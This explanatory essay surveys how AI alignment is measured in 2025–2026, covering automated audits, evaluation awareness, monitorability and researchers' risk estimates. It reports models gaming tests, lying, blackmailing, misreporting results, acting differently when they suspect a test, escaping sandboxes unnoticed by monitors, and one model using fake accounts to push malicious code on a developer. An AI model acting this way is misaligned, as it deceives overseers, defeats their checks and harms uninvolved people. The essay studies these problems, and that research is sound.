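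1. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate. The model they want to test, called the target, might be a shopping assistant on the dark web, or might face imminent shutdown unless it harms people.
2. The auditing agent interacts with the target and tries to get it to misbehave.
3. A separate judge model reads the record and scores the target's conduct.

In the shopping scenario, the auditor could begin with harmless purchases, see what the target refuses, and word its next request accordingly. This makes an audit harder to pass than a fixed list of requests, but it also means that no two models face quite the same test. A cleverer auditor or a stricter judge will also change the scores, so a fair comparison needs the same auditor and judge for every model. Leike calls the method very imperfect, but still the best measure of alignment so far.

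### The improvement in 2025

Early in 2025, the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were behaving badly, and Leike was nervous enough to write a memo about it inside Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed programming tests, o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, though Anthropic corrected most of the deception before release.

Leike says the memo "didn't age well". Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in Anthropic's audits than the two Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and Leike rates GPT-5.2 as highly as Opus 4.5. Fixed tests, users' impressions and the fall in blackmail to almost nothing also suggested that alignment had improved.

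The improvement is impressive because developers were increasing reinforcement learning throughout the period, and there was good reason to expect that to make models worse. One lucky training run at one company can't explain it. But Anthropic also used the audits to decide what to fix, which made them a target as well as a measure, so Goodhart's law applies. The gains at OpenAI and Google may be cleaner evidence in this respect, since those companies had less reason to tune their models to Anthropic's audits.

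In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but that the improvement is too slow to match the rising stakes. He calls the graphs fake because they show his intuitions rather than data.

A new model can overstep its instructions in a smaller share of tasks than its predecessor and still do so more often in total. To use hypothetical figures, suppose an agent oversteps in one task in 400, and people give it 1,000 tasks a day. Its successor oversteps half as often, so people trust it with 10,000 tasks a day. The number of oversteps rises from 2.5 a day to 12.5. If people also hand over more important tasks, the harm grows faster than the number of oversteps.

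Barak lists dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to deliberate attacks among the unsolved problems, and adds that researchers have mostly studied one model in an isolated conversation rather than many agents working together. For Barak, the best news is that alignment kept improving after models had outgrown reliable human supervision. Models have shown no significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use them to monitor one another. Barak warns that if that changed, even measuring alignment would be hard. Automated audits depend on the same condition, since the auditor and the judge are both models.

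### A setback and a recovery

Claude Mythos 5 departed from the 2025 trend. In July 2026, while AISI was testing its hacking ability, the model attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

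Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less inclined than earlier models to escape from a sandbox in Anthropic's controlled tests. A sandbox is an enclosure meant to limit what a model can reach.

Comparison with Mythos 5 makes other models look better, though. Both Anthropic and AISI had found it the most aggressive model they tested, so better behaviour afterwards could reflect one unusually bad model rather than a steady decline in misbehaviour.

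The speed of the recovery can still encourage an optimist, as it fits Garriga-Alonso's picture of developers who notice failures and repair them. The risk rating has not recovered in the same way. Anthropic kept it at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and in an outside review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the models after Mythos 5 behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, the two explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated.

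Evaluation awareness is common. In AISI's work for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. The same figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, though, and even a model that always suspects a test could behave exactly as it would elsewhere. Models' written statements are also a poor guide to how often they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only the disclosures would wrongly suggest that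 awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths.

Researchers can partly get around this by examining the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for this reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a definite choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The complaint in the title is fair, because these scores give little idea of how the choices would have differed without the awareness, or whether they would have been better or worse.

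Leike thinks awareness of being tested played only a minor part in the 2025 improvement, mainly because Opus 4.5 behaved better after Anthropic removed the training data that had made it suspect tests. Anthropic also estimated the effect of awareness from the model's internal activity, and the audits agreed with what users were noticing in ordinary use, where there was no test to detect. Leike does not make this claim about other companies' models.

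A finding from Apollo Research seems to conflict with this. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Both results could be right. Removing training data also removes whatever else the data taught, so Opus 4.5 may have improved for a reason unrelated to suspicion of being tested. The effect of awareness may also differ between models.

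Measured alignment does seem to differ between Claude models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
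|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, cheating fell by about 40% from the older model to the newer one, compared with 87% when the line was included. On this evidence, both explanations of the improvement are partly right, because the newer model cheats less with or without the line, and recognising a test makes the improvement look about twice as large. peralice calls the results very tentative. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice picked this line because it had looked the most telling in earlier work. The task may also have looked like a test even without the line, in which case 34% underestimates how often the model would cheat in ordinary work.

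Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's reconstruction of the July incident, Mythos 5 frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It could give the right answer without acting on it, whereas the amplification argument depends on models doing both. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

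### What the judges can recognise

An audit score also depends on how much misbehaviour the judge can detect. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad runs and 1% of good ones, and a model misbehaves in 10% of runs. The judge will flag 9.9% of all runs. If the next model misbehaves in only 1% of runs, the judge will flag 1.9%. But the judge will also flag 1.9% if the next model misbehaves as often as the first, but so subtly that the judge catches only a tenth of the bad runs. Only someone who can recognise the subtle cases could tell these two possibilities apart.

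Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a larger benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Its explanations were so convincing that peralice at first took the flagged runs for grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used, which a person could still discover by checking the code.

Leike describes current alignment work as being "on easy mode". Models are not yet really superhuman, so people can read and understand their outputs and see whether a fix has worked. Once models do things that people can't follow, developers will be trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust.

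*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) builds a longer argument on the same point. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human, but worries about *ground truth*, a reliable way to establish whether a given behaviour was good. While people have ground truth, they can find a problem, try a remedy and check the result. An overseer less capable than the system may not have it.

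On this view, the failures that developers have fixed so far were the easy ones. The models wrote out their bad reasoning and misbehaved openly, and researchers could invent scenarios that brought the behaviour out. Hubinger expects this to change, partly because of the characters that models learn to play. A weak model can imitate a scheming computer from a film, but is bad at imitating what a real superintelligence would do, so training doesn't reward the attempt. A stronger model would be better at imitating a superintelligence, and a misaligned character of that kind could be much harder to catch than one that resorts to blackmail.

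Hubinger worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company for profit. Such tasks reward an agent for gathering money and influence, and might produce one that behaves well during training to keep its goals from being changed. Developers had done little training of this kind when Hubinger wrote the essay, so the good behaviour of 2025 models was weak evidence about how models trained this way would behave.

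Optimists can fairly say that nobody has observed this, and that the same argument could be made about any run of good results. The argument can be tested, however, because developers could train small models on long tasks and see what happens. Hubinger proposes such experiments and also thinks studying models' internal activity is promising. A more capable model may be better at behaving well in a test, but there is no obvious reason it should be better at not thinking about the test.

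Meanwhile, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技 reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can't help if the model no longer needs to write it out.

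In another of these tests, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Even with its safeguards switched off, the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because a model can be less inclined to leave a sandbox but better at leaving unnoticed when asked to. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

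AI might also help to fix its own failures. Leike argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They could still check its work because it would be in their own field. By January 2026 Claude was already writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. The plan is most promising where researchers can measure progress. For example, an automated researcher could look for training methods that improve a model's audit scores, though people would then have to check those methods on cases the audits don't cover.

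A model's ability to decide which research is worth doing is harder to measure. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers, but thinks researchers can work round this by letting models try many ideas and filtering the results. Barak doubts that current alignment is good enough to leave the rest to AI, and expects progress to take many rounds of experiments. Hubinger supports the plan but wants people to keep working on the hard problems themselves, because they have to align the automated researcher first, and a race between companies may leave the researcher too little time.

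### How researchers changed their estimates

Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. Dalrymple found current models more aligned than expected and is optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones.

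Hubinger's view changed less. The essay lowers the estimated chance that pretraining alone produces a catastrophic problem from 5–10% to 1–5%, but doesn't revise the two larger figures Hubinger gave in 2024 for reinforcement learning.

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | 5–8% | Human extinction caused by AI, even with no further progress on alignment |
| Hubinger, 2024 | 10–15% | A catastrophic problem because reinforcement learning selects a misaligned character |
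| Hubinger, 2024 | 20–25% | A catastrophic problem arising from reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world |
| Hubinger, 2025 | 1–5% | A catastrophic problem arising from pretraining alone |
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research | 7% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment, if the world coordinates and invests heavily in safety |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

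These estimates rest on different assumptions and cover different outcomes, so it would be a mistake to average them or to rank the people by optimism. Greenblatt's 7% assumes a great effort to reduce the risk, while Dalrymple's similar 5–8% assumes no further progress on alignment. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, since the term includes the permanent loss of human control, and things could go really badly in many ways that fall short of either. The period also matters, because a constant 10% risk per decade compounds to about 27% over thirty years.

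Even one person's figures can be hard to combine. If Hubinger's 2024 figures for reinforcement learning still held and all three problems were independent, the chance of at least one of them occurring would be between 29% and 39%. That would not be an estimate of extinction risk, because a catastrophic problem might not kill everyone.

A change in an estimate can be more informative than the estimate itself, because it shows how much weight someone gives to recent evidence. Moving from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of Dalrymple's two ranges, requires evidence about twelve times as likely if humanity survives AI as if it doesn't. Good behaviour by current models could justify that change for someone who had expected models to behave badly in the lead-up to a disaster. Hubinger expects today's models to behave fairly well whether or not alignment later proves hard, so on that view their good behaviour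 should change the estimate very little.
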